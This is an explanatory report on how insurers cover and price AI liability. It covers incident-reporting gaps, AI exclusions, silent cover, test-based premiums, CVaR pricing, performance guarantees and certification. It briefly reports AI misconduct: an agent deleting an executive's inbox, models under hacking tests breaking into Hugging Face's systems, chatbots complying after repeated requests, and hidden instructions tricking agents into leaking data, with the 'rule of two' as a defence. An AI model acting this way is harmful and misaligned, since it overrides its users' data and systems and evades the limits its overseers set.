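Some failures go unrecorded because nobody notices them. A crash is easy to spot, but Trout and colleagues note that an agent can appear healthy while producing plausible wrong answers. Even a failure that someone notices can be hard to reconstruct. After an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, it was not straightforward to establish exactly what the agent had done and why, according to *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* by Li, an actuary. Li blames sparse logs and the fact that such agents do not behave the same way every time.

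Firms have good reasons to keep quiet about failures. Publicity hurts their reputation, and a frank internal report can become evidence against them in court. Many disputes end in private settlements, and the rest can take years. Insurers want loss data in general, but in any one lawsuit they want their customer to win. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information for that reason. Trout and colleagues also doubt that voluntary schemes will ever persuade developers to share near misses that make them look bad.

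Insurers also keep their loss data from each other. A company with better data than its rivals can pick safer customers, so it has little reason to share it. According to Trout and colleagues, American competition law does not prevent sharing, because the McCarran–Ferguson Act lets insurers pool claims data.

Much of the information never reaches insurers because they do not ask for it. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 market participants, nearly all of them underwriters. The association reported that insurers collect little data on AI use when they underwrite, and that most of the answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". So an insurer that received an AI claim would often not know how many of its other customers used the same kind of system.

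Nearly half of those surveyed thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people about different things, so the gap may be less worrying than it looks. A business may have adequate controls on a simple chatbot but no mature policy for agents it barely uses. Trout and colleagues also accept that underwriters may have selected better-than-average customers, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

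### Two models for sharing records

People who want better records of AI losses often point to aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator. Pilots and air traffic controllers report errors and near misses, and NASA removes the details that would identify them. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year about events the regulator would otherwise not hear of. It works because NASA does not punish those who report, and because reporting gives them limited protection from penalties.

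Malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers responded with the Closed Claims Project. It collects confidential files on claims that insurers have finished handling and bases recommendations on patterns in what went wrong. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for anaesthetists who adopted the recommended practices.

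Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%, and premiums fell substantially. Trout and colleagues write that experts widely regard the project and similar work by mutual insurers as a major cause of the improvement. The figures alone cannot show how much the project contributed, because medicine changed in other ways over those two decades. The share of severe claims is especially hard to interpret, since it would also fall if patients made more claims for minor injuries.

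Aviation reports arrive quickly and include near misses, but they don't include costs. Closed claims do, though they arrive only after the dispute is over. A delay of several years mattered little in anaesthesia, because a lesson from an old case still applied to the next patient. It matters more for AI, because the model in the claim may have been replaced several times before the file closes.

Both have inspired proposals for AI. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that combines public reports with private claims, and want the US standards agency, NIST, to consider a confidential reporting system like the one in aviation. They also ask governments to make firms disclose severe incidents. CSIS proposes much the same in two tracks. NIST could start the voluntary track without new legislation. The compulsory one, for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure,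 would probably need a statute, which could also stop plaintiffs from obtaining the reports for use in court. (Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed AI verifiers, paid for the CSIS research, and CSIS expects the verifiers' reports to feed into the database.)

Both supporters and critics of AI insurance want better incident reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff, who are critics, want regulators to require standardised incident data. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that gives developers of the most capable models 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but Trout and colleagues note that much of this information will go only to the authorities, so insurers could not use it.

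Reports of AI failures may be easier to share than reports of hacking incidents. A report of an unpatched software flaw might help criminals, but a report that a chatbot invented a medical billing code does not. Some reports of AI failures would still be useful to attackers, such as a description of the hidden instructions that tricked an agent into sending out private data.

A more basic problem with the proposals is that actuaries need to know how much AI is used in each sector, as well as how many incidents occur, to estimate base rates. CSIS expects them to start making these estimates once enough incidents have accumulated by sector and type of use. In a voluntary system, the number of reports can also rise simply because more people have heard of it. The preliminary list of database fields that Trout and colleagues suggest includes the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss and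 the cause, but not the amount of use. Elsewhere they do propose that insurers obtain usage data from the companies that supply the models, which an insurer would need to combine with the incident data to calculate a rate.

### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Insurers have begun to respond without waiting for better records. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Three of its optional exclusions for generative AI (CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08) took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses for injury and damage to other people. Rosanes reports that they let insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI.

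The wording defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues think this definition works well enough for an exclusion, but it doesn't distinguish a program that drafts an advertisement from an agent that runs a company's purchasing, though the two carry quite different risks.

Some insurers have gone further. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W. R. Berkley had proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an insurer could refuse a claim because the plaintiff said AI was involved, even if it was not. The exclusion also applies to professional liability policies, which cover bad advice and other errors in a firm's work. The ISO exclusions would probably have little effect on the lender in the running example, because its customers lose money but suffer no injury. Berkley's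 exclusion could remove the cover the lender needs.

More than 60 American insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, most of them with the ISO wording. On 23 April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. An approved exclusion has no effect until an insurer puts it in a contract, so this figure does not show how many policies exclude AI. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it.

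Exclusions for AI agents may follow. CSIS reports that Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that ISO was working on them, though CSIS says in one passage that ISO is "drafting" the exclusions and in another that it is "weighing" them. CSIS wants state regulators to agree on how broad such exclusions should be before insurers adopt them, so that the phrase "actual or alleged" is not copied from one set of forms to the next.

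Some insurers are instead selling affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses. CFC, a British specialist insurer, added affirmative AI wording to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Limits on specialist AI policies are still modest, at about $25–50 million per customer.

### How much cover is silent?

A policy that neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI provides silent cover. Neither side knows what the insurer has promised until a court decides. The insurer may have to pay for losses it did not price, and the customer may have no cover. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. Those claims were not about AI agents, but the ruling shows that an older policy may not cover a new kind of harm.

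In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A review of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If a user must be an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

Trout and colleagues state that, as of March 2026, silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. News reports have repeated the figure widely, but it is unclear what it measures. The passage that gives it cites another work and offers no calculation. "Exposure" could mean the number of policies, their total limits, or the losses insurers should expect, and each would give a different percentage. Expected losses would be the most useful measure, but insurers lack the data to calculate them.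 The same passage quotes a warning that many insurers do not know how exposed they are to AI, so it is difficult to see how anyone could know the share so precisely.

Some of the report's authors have a commercial interest in AI insurance. AIUC sells affirmative cover for AI agents and the accompanying certificate, and Fortune (2025) reports that its chief executive, Rune Kvist, expects insurance for agents to become big business. Several co-authors work for insurers and brokers that could profit from new AI policies. Others work at Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to the report, only Trout, as corresponding author, necessarily endorses every claim in it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign to sell new policies.

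The general direction of the claim is still plausible because affirmative policies are new and few, and the exclusions have had little time to reach customers' contracts. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risk. But Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis that professional liability insurers moved away from silence during 2025 by either promising AI cover or excluding it, and AIUC locates some of the silent exposure in professional liability for technology firms. It seems safe to say that much of the exposure is silent, and probably most of it, but the precise figure of 90% has no published basis.

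### Mapping 55 threats against 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues took a more transparent approach in a study first dated May 2026. They listed 55 ways AI can cause a loss, such as invented answers, biased decisions and deepfake fraud. They paired each with 26 insurance items, making 1,430 combinations. The items were 14 products that claim to cover AI, six older types of policy, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded each combination from public material, with AI models helping to find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion.

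| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The study neither confirms nor refutes AIUC's 90% estimate, although only 27.5% of the combinations with a position are silent. It gives each combination the same weight, regardless of how much insurance it represents. Standard cyber insurance, which dozens of insurers sell, is one of the 26 items, and so is a single start-up's AI policy. More than half of the items are products designed to cover AI, so affirmative positions were likely to be common.

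The coders also counted affirmative coverage generously. If an insurer's website said that a product covered "hallucination" (invented answers), they marked it as affirmative without seeing the contract. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and call their figure an upper bound. They were much stricter with exclusions. They marked Berkley's wording as excluding 39 of the 55 threats and the ISO wording as excluding only three, though they say a court might read the ISO wording far more broadly. They report no financial interest in the companies they studied.

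CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that shows much wider gaps in coverage than Leung and colleagues' matrix. It compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations, or about 80%, as excluded. The two probably differ mainly because the Geneva table counts a risk as excluded even where nobody would expect a policy to cover it, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. Leung and colleagues assign no position to such combinations.

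The Leung study found that insurers treat different threats unevenly. They claim that several products cover invented answers, copyright infringement and drift (the gradual decline in a model's accuracy), but make no such claim for "shadow AI" (employees' use of AI tools without permission). Cover also doesn't match the incident record. In the companion paper, seven products covered drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. A database of public incidents would miss drift even if it were common, because a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news, so this mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that insurers are covering the wrong risks.

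Security researchers warn that an agent is easy to exploit if it can read private data, receive material from untrusted sources and send messages to the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the attack. Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covered or excluded the combination, and no sign that insurers priced it. A company that made its agent safer by removing one of the abilities therefore could not expect a lower premium.

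### The effect on the insured

Silent cover has the same effect on the lender as flat pricing. The lender's safeguard does not lower its premium, even though the insurer may have to pay if the system misleads customers.

An exclusion leaves the lender uninsured against AI losses. If the lender has enough assets to pay damages, it has more reason to buy the safeguard than it did under silent cover, when its policy didn't mention AI. But it has to estimate for itself how likely a loss is and how much the safeguard would help, because no insurer has priced either. If the lender can't pay damages, the customers it harms may go uncompensated.

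Exclusions also keep the loss record thin. An insurer that covers AI losses silently receives the claims, even if it files them under another category, while one that excludes them doesn't have to investigate or pay any claims it receives. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies that lose cover to buy it back separately, and Munich Re would be among the sellers. Claims on those separate policies would start to build a record. If companies go without cover instead, insurers that excluded AI for lack of data will have no more data when the policies come up for renewal.

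## How is an AI system priced when it has almost no loss record?

An insurer that sells AI cover today has to estimate expected losses without relying on past claims. It can test the system, build scenarios that trace a failure from its cause to its cost, rely on expert judgment, or use rough proxies such as the customer's revenue and sector. Most pricing methods combine several of these, because testing shows how often a system fails but not how much the failures cost.

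Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results as a substitute for claims data. They argue that a test measures one system, while a class average hides the difference between two chatbots that run on the same model with different safeguards. A test also measures the current version, while claims often concern versions the developer has already replaced.

### A price based on test results

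Suppose an insurer asks a company's customer-service chatbot 2,000 realistic questions, and six of the answers are harmful. The measured error rate is 0.3%, but with so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11% to 0.65%.

To turn the error rate into money, the insurer needs to know how much people use the chatbot, how often an error leads to a claim, and what a claim costs. Say customers ask it a million questions a year, one harmful error in 1,000 produces a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000. The expected loss is then:

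1,000,000 × 0.003 × 0.001 × $20,000 = $60,000

With a loading of 35% of the premium, the company pays about $92,300. If the true error rate is at the top of the interval, the expected loss is $130,000 and the premium should be $200,000.

The error rate is the best-supported number in this calculation. The other two ranges below are illustrative, but an insurer without claims data could easily be that unsure of both values.

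| Assumption | Range | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.11% to 0.65% | $22,000 to $130,000 |
| Share of errors that lead to a claim | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | $6,000 to $600,000 |
| Average cost of a claim | $5,000 to $100,000 | $15,000 to $300,000 |

More trials would narrow the first range. In the taxi example, full credibility took 1,082 claims. At an error rate of 0.3%, a test would produce that many errors in about 361,000 trials, which a computer could run quickly if it could also grade the answers. But more trials wouldn't show what share of errors lead to a claim, which matters most here. That share depends on how many customers notice an error, find a lawyer and win.

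An insurer can get the overall premium wrong and still reward safety. If a safeguard halves the error rate, it halves the expected loss whether one error in 100 leads to a claim or one in 10,000. But the discount in dollars depends on that claim rate. An expensive safeguard would pay for itself by halving an expected loss of $600,000, but not by halving one of $6,000.

The insurer also has to show that the safeguard works. Suppose the chatbot makes six errors in 2,000 trials without the safeguard and three in another 2,000 with it. Even if the safeguard did nothing, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the error rate at the usual significance level, the insurer would need about 16,000 trials of each version.

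### When tests do not resemble real use

The confidence interval covers only sampling error, so it is reliable only if the test questions resemble the ones customers will ask. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 questions were easy and produced two errors, while the other 200 were hard and produced four. The error rate is about 0.11% on easy questions and 2% on hard ones. If 30% of customers' questions are hard, instead of the 10% in the test, the overall error rate rises to 0.68% and the expected loss to about $136,000, which is above the top of the interval. A larger test with the same mix of questions would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be too low.

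The insurer can correct for this if it records errors by type of question and gets the actual mix of questions from the company's logs. Questions that nobody thought to include are harder to correct for. The interval also assumes that errors are independent. If the chatbot has learned a wrong refund policy, it may repeat the same mistake to every customer who asks about refunds, and the claims will arrive together.

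Trout and colleagues recommend several types of test because they measure different things. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that let an insurer compare systems, but Trout and colleagues consider them too imprecise for pricing a particular use. Performance evaluations imitate the work the system will actually do, so they can provide an error rate. Red teaming shows how badly the system can fail when someone attacks it. In chaos testing, which comes from software engineering, testers deliberately break one part of a multi-agent system to see whether the failure spreads.

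Long conversations need separate tests. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request on the first attempt may comply by the tenth, and a test with one question per conversation would miss this. A discount for good test scores also gives the developer a reason to prepare for the test. If the developer knows the questions, it can fix those answers without making the system safer for customers.

### From errors to costs

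Trout and colleagues offer a pricing formula that combines tests with other evidence:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and exposure is the amount of AI use. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for correlated losses. The formula is only a sketch, and an insurer that applied it literally could count the same thing twice. For example, a good filter already lowers the probability of error in tests, so an insurer that also included it in the system factor would give the discount twice. The insurer could also charge far too much if it took the worst losses found by red teaming and multiplied them by the probability of an ordinary error.

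To estimate severity, the insurer can often use data on losses that did not involve AI. Trout and colleagues point out that a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. The same applies to bad financial advice and data breaches.

Where no similar losses exist, the insurer can estimate the loss from a scenario. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) does this for a system that diagnoses Covid-19. A false positive sends a healthy person home, where Ge and Zhu assume people are 20% less productive. For someone who earns $250 a day and isolates for ten days, the loss is 0.2 × $250 × 10, or $500. Ge and Zhu then add an amount for the AI's unpredictability and multiply the total by the number of users.

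Ge and Zhu assume that the developer cannot reduce the part of the expected loss that comes from unpredictability, which weakens the reward for safety. If errors account for $60,000 of the expected loss and unpredictability for another $60,000, halving the errors cuts the total by only a quarter. Ge and Zhu expect unpredictability to shrink as people learn more about AI, and want premiums to fall with it.

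The same error can cost one customer nothing and another millions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) therefore proposes pricing each run of an agent from a log of its actions. The method scores each action on factors such as whether anyone can reverse it and how far the damage could spread, and combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. In a simulated portfolio, its average pricing error was $569 per run, compared with $17,700 when every customer of a product paid the same price. That single price overcharged customers with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 per run and undercharged financial firms by up to $55,000.

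Xu and colleagues wrote the rules that generate the simulated losses, so the small pricing error does not show that the method would predict real claims. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 losses that the rules had assigned, but the reviewers had no real claims to compare them with. The risk score is useful but far from a precise price. On 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, it ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

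Xu and colleagues also conclude that an insurer can price an agent this way only if the agent does a defined job with limited permissions, because the runs of an unrestricted, general-purpose agent have too little in common. If insurers adopted this rule, companies would have to restrict their agents to get cover, which might do more for safety than a small premium discount.

### Expert judgment and proxies

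Underwriters have to judge some things that neither tests nor scenarios measure well. Trout and colleagues suggest asking who manages AI risk at the company, what powers they have, and whether they understand the main safeguards. A manager who can't explain the "rule of two", one of their examples, probably isn't enforcing it. The rule allows an agent at most two of the three abilities that together make it easy to exploit.

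A rating schedule makes such judgments more consistent by giving points for each precaution. American property insurers use one that scores a community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5 on factors such as its water supply and fire department, and owners in communities with better scores pay less. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for AI agents. But insurers would have to use judgment to decide how many points each safeguard earns until they had claims to check the score against.

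Revenue and sector are much easier to find out. They are also somewhat informative, since an agent's mistakes at a bank will usually cost more than mistakes with a shop's stock. But they do not distinguish a company that uses AI only to summarise occasional documents from one of the same size that has automated all its customer service. The usage data that Trout and colleagues want from model providers would measure exposure more accurately, much as devices in commercial vehicles record driving, but would not show how careful a company is.

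The insurer can reward care only by lowering the premium for the safeguards themselves. Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance and about 40% in nuclear insurance as models for AI. The lender in the first section needed a discount of about 20%, so either would have been enough.

### Pricing for the worst outcomes

Two AI systems with the same expected loss can cost different amounts to insure. If one loses $120,000 every year, the insurer can collect that amount and pay it out. If the other usually loses nothing but occasionally loses millions, the insurer must hold capital in reserve and pay investors for it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the size of those bad outcomes as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

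Suppose a system has a 2% chance each year of losing $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $10 million. Its expected loss is $20,000 + $100,000, or $120,000. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% with a $10 million loss, the 2% with a $1 million loss, and another 2% with no loss at all. Their average is:

(0.01 × $10 million + 0.02 × $1 million + 0.02 × $0) ÷ 0.05 = $2.4 million

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, turn this measure into a premium:

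premium = (1 + μ) × expected payout + r × (CVaR of the payout − expected payout)

Here μ, the loading for administration and profit, is set at 15%, and r, what the insurer pays each year for a dollar of capital, is set at 6%. If the policy has no limit, the first part of the premium is $138,000 and the second is $136,800, for a total of about $275,000. The system that loses exactly $120,000 every year would cost only the first part, $138,000, to insure.

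The premium depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the chance of the $10 million loss is really 2%, CVaR rises to $4.4 million and the premium to about $504,000. An insurer cannot tell from a few thousand trials whether a disaster is a one-in-50-year or a one-in-100-year event.

Limits make the price less sensitive to such guesses, but they also weaken the incentive. With a limit of $1 million, the insurer pays the same amount for either loss, and the premium falls to about $69,000. A safeguard that stops the $10 million loss from growing beyond $1 million would cut the expected loss by three-quarters, from $120,000 to $30,000, but it would not change the premium. Without the safeguard, the company would have to pay the $9 million above the limit itself, so it still has a reason to buy the safeguard unless it is judgment-proof.

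### A decision threshold as a condition of cover

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki use CVaR to set both the price of cover and a condition for it. They study systems that make yes-or-no decisions, using AI that reads mammograms as an example. The AI gives each image a score, and the hospital calls the patient back if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms.

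The proposed policy would require the threshold that minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR). An insurer could enforce this because the threshold is a single number in the software, which makes it easier to verify than most other safety measures. The customer would log each score and the threshold in force, and the insurer could refuse any claim that arose from a decision made at a different threshold.

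There is no record of claims against AI mammography, so Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki built 1,000 cost scenarios from data on medical malpractice and treatment. They assumed that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. The starting cost of a claim was $250,000 for routine screening and $500,000 for diagnostic tests, which are for patients with symptoms or suspicious findings. They then compared the required threshold with the one that makes the most correct decisions and the one that minimises expected loss.

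| | Routine screening | Diagnostic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations a year | 50,000 | 6,000 |
| Patients with cancer | 0.8% | 15% |
| Cancers caught at the required threshold | 67% | 98% |
| Cancers caught at the lowest-expected-loss threshold | 16% | 86% |
| Cancers caught at the most accurate threshold | about 1% | 61% |
| Extra CVaR at the lowest-expected-loss threshold | 51% | 74% |
| Extra CVaR at the most accurate threshold | 77% | 297% |

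The comparison with the most accurate threshold is not very informative for screening. Since 99.2% of the women are healthy, an AI that calls everyone healthy is right 99.2% of the time. The most accurate threshold comes close to doing that, so no hospital would use it. The 16% for the threshold with the lowest expected loss is more disturbing. It is so low because the model counts a missed cancer at what the provider expects to pay for it, and few missed cancers lead to a payment. A premium based on liability also leaves out the harm from missed cancers that lead to no payment.

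Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki next estimate what cover would be worth, with limits of $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. A firm that already uses the required threshold gains 7–8% of its CVaR. In diagnostic tests, a firm that switches to it from the most accurate threshold gains 105%. But in screening, a firm that switches from the threshold that minimises its expected loss ends up 4% worse off, because the extra false alarms cost more than the reduction in CVaR is worth. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki therefore suggest that insurers let some customers choose their threshold and vary the premium accordingly.

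Most of these gains come from assuming that an uninsured firm holds capital against its AI liability. No rule sets how much it must hold, so Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki borrow from bank regulation. In their model, each dollar of CVaR costs an uninsured firm 32 cents a year. This charge accounts for 95 of the 105 percentage points in the diagnostic case, so a firm that does not hold capital in this way would gain far less from the policy.

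They also estimate that a premium discount for having radiologists review the AI's decisions would justify reviewing about a third of screening examinations and just under half of diagnostic ones. A firm that also counted its uninsured losses and the cost of its capital would have every examination reviewed. These shares depend on the assumed costs and benefits of review, but the gap shows how a premium that covers only part of the loss can encourage too little care.

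The method is hard to apply to chatbots and agents, which have no single threshold for an insurer to set. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki leave generative AI to later research.

### Munich Re's performance guarantee

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, observes that the risks of AI agents do not fit neatly into existing types of insurance. Sellers of affirmative cover therefore have to decide which events trigger a payment, and that choice affects how they can price it.

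Munich Re's aiSure mostly covers performance guarantees, in which an AI company promises its customer a certain result and Munich Re pays if the system falls short. Mosaic, a specialist insurer that sells the cover with Munich Re, told The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, that it sets the threshold separately for each risk. A threshold might be catching 95% of defects or 98% of fraud. Mosaic offers up to €15 million of cover. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* reports that outages, data breaches and negligent deployment are left to the customer's other policies.

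Such a guarantee avoids the weakest assumption in the chatbot example, which is how many errors lead to lawsuits. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that aiSure requires no legal liability, so if a fraud detector misses a $500 theft, the loss is $500. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, small losses, which are also the easiest to estimate from tests.

Suppose a company promises to catch 98% of 10,000 frauds a year, which average $500 each. If it catches only 97%, it misses 100 more frauds than the guarantee allows, and the insurer pays $50,000. To price the guarantee, the insurer has to know both the average result and how much results vary. According to the technology publication Emerj, Munich Re estimates the whole probability distribution of the performance measure before it sets the threshold. Munich Re (2023) says its review includes stress tests and variation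 over time and between subsets of the data.

If the detector catches 98.5% of frauds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and normally distributed results, the expected payout is about $2,100. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the expected payout rises to about $9,900. This fits Munich Re's statement that a model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium. Munich Re has not published a price scale showing how much a better result lowers the premium.

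Even so, a low premium for a guarantee does not necessarily mean that the system is good. A detector that catches 90% of frauds on average, with a guarantee of 89.5%, would cost the same to insure as one that catches 98.5%, with a guarantee of 98%, if their results varied equally. The first detector misses nearly seven times as many frauds. Customers can compare guarantees, so competition may still push sellers to improve, but people outside the contract get no such protection.

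Munich Re also sells cover with other triggers. In one of its examples, a bank replaces its property valuers with AI, and the policy pays when the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Other versions cover lawsuits over discrimination and copyright. Tests are less helpful for these lawsuits, because courts do not apply the measures engineers use. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* notes that mathematical definitions of bias differ from the legal one, and nobody yet knows which measure of similarity between two images a judge will accept.

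Armilla also tests AI systems before it offers cover, so its underwriters can start from measured performance. But as with the other AI policies, no claims history is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether systems that did better in its tests later led to lower losses.

### AIUC's certificate

AIUC judges the agents it insures by its own standard, AIUC-1. Fortune reports that auditors try to make an agent invent facts, leak data or act dangerously, and that the price of cover reflects how safe the agent is. An agent keeps its AIUC-1 certificate only if it reaches set scores in tests that auditors repeat every quarter.

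Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards. Their treatment of invented answers shows how much each could tell an underwriter:

| Standard | What it says about invented answers | Sets a required test score? | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Does not mention them | No | Probably every five years |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Recommends safeguards | No | Every few years |
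| STAR for AI | Has a general control for invalid outputs | No | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | Requires specific safeguards, such as filters and citations | Yes | Quarterly |

AIUC led the report, and the co-authors from outside the company take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better. The comparison also lists AIUC-1's disadvantages: it is more rigid and burdensome than the others, and it keeps changing.

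A certificate on its own is a poor basis for a discount, because an agent that barely passes gets the same certificate as one that makes half as many errors. The detailed scores would be more useful, and Trout and colleagues want underwriters to reward companies that share them. AIUC has not published a discount schedule, so outsiders cannot check how closely its premiums follow the scores.

Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need limits 10 to 100 times higher than today's maximum of about $50 million. A policy's exclusions matter as much as its limit. To control correlated losses, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including its invented answers. That could exclude much of what the buyer of a chatbot policy is worried about. They admit that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model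 or the company's own configuration caused an error. The insurer and the customer would have to argue about the cause after the loss.

### Pricing from lawsuits

Testudo, which insures companies against lawsuits over generative AI, uses litigation data to assess the risk. The data shows which kinds of business get sued and what plaintiffs allege, which laboratory tests can't show. Suppose plaintiffs file 40 suits a year against a sector of 20,000 companies, and each suit costs $500,000 to defend and settle. Each company then has an average 0.2% chance of being sued in a given year, so the expected annual loss is $1,000 per company.

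Testudo can use lawsuit data to set a starting price for a customer's sector without testing the customer's system. But to reward a company for making its chatbot safer, the insurer would also need evidence about that company's system.

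## Do risk-based premiums make the insured more careful?

Even a correctly priced discount for a safeguard won't reduce accidents if customers ignore it. AI insurance is too new for anyone to have measured how AI companies respond, but economists have studied how insurance affects gas stations, drivers and employers. Their results suggest that risk-based premiums can reduce accidents, and that insurance that doesn't take the customer's behaviour into account can increase them.

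### The dispute among legal scholars

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of the work of regulators and courts. An insurer has to decide which safety measures are worthwhile before a loss, and find out what happened and who caused it afterwards. Supporters of this view cite insurers that enforced safety codes, audited their customers, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws.

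Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Sceptics cite insurers that failed to control moral hazard, failed to cooperate with each other, undercharged to win market share, encouraged box-ticking, or helped customers hide information. Schwarcz and Wolff later made a similar case about AI, based largely on cyber insurance.

According to Trout, both camps accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm. They disagree about how often it does, how much, and under what conditions.

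The answer depends on the comparison. Trout asks whether an insured firm is more careful than it would be without insurance, which is a harder test than comparing a risk-based premium with a flat one.

### When insurance can improve on no insurance

The first of two steps in Trout's framework is to ask how careful the firm would be without insurance. If it would already take the right amount of care, the insurer can at best undo the moral hazard that its own policy creates.

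In the first section's example, a lender that can pay its debts buys the $30,000 safeguard even when uninsured, so a well-priced policy does not reduce harm. An uninsured lender that owns only $1 million would not buy it. If the law made this second lender insure the full $5 million, the safeguard would cut its premium by $76,900, so the lender would buy it and harm would fall.

Being judgment-proof is one of several reasons why a firm may take too little care. Trout calls these reasons distortions, and his others include:

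- Customers may be unable to tell a safe product from a dangerous one, so safety does not help the seller.
- Safety research is expensive at the start, and competitors can copy the results.
- In a race for market share, other research may pay better than safety research.
- One firm's accident can ruin a whole industry's reputation, so each firm would like the others to pay for preventing it.
- A firm close to bankruptcy may cut its safety budget to survive.
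- A firm that expects a government rescue does not expect to bear its worst losses.
- Managers may be overconfident, or may ignore disasters that seem unlikely.

A risk-based premium corrects only some of these problems. Trout concedes that insurers that only charged each firm its expected losses would not change a race for market share, because each firm would face the same trade-off as before.

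Insurers can do more to reduce risk when they pay for safety work themselves. Suppose a research project costs $1 million and would save each of five AI companies $400,000 in expected losses. No single company would pay for it, but an insurer that covered all five would, because it would save $2 million in expected losses. If each company had a different insurer, no single insurer would pay for it either. This is partly why Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the largest AI developers, ideally a mutual. He cites American car insurers, which jointly fund crash tests and safety research, but says insurers seldom cooperate like this.

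The effect of insurance on firms in financial distress is more contentious. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm's care depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it. If the main danger is an accident, the firm may take too much care. If the main danger is poor sales, it takes even less care than its lack of assets would suggest, because every dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help such firms. Trout replies that insurers can also refuse cover or insist on a safety code. But a start-up running out of cash may find a large premium as hard to pay as a large safety budget, so his reply is strongest where the firm cannot operate without insurance.

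The second step is to ask whether insurers will correct the distortion. Trout says this depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. For example, a fast-changing risk is harder for insurers to control because precautions go out of date, and a captive insurer is a poor check on the company that owns it. He concludes that insurers could do a lot to make frontier AI safer, but are unlikely to do it unless the government requires AI developers to buy suitable cover.

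Trout draws mostly on economic theory and does not estimate how large each effect is. His framework is useful for deciding where to look for an improvement, but data are needed to determine whether the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

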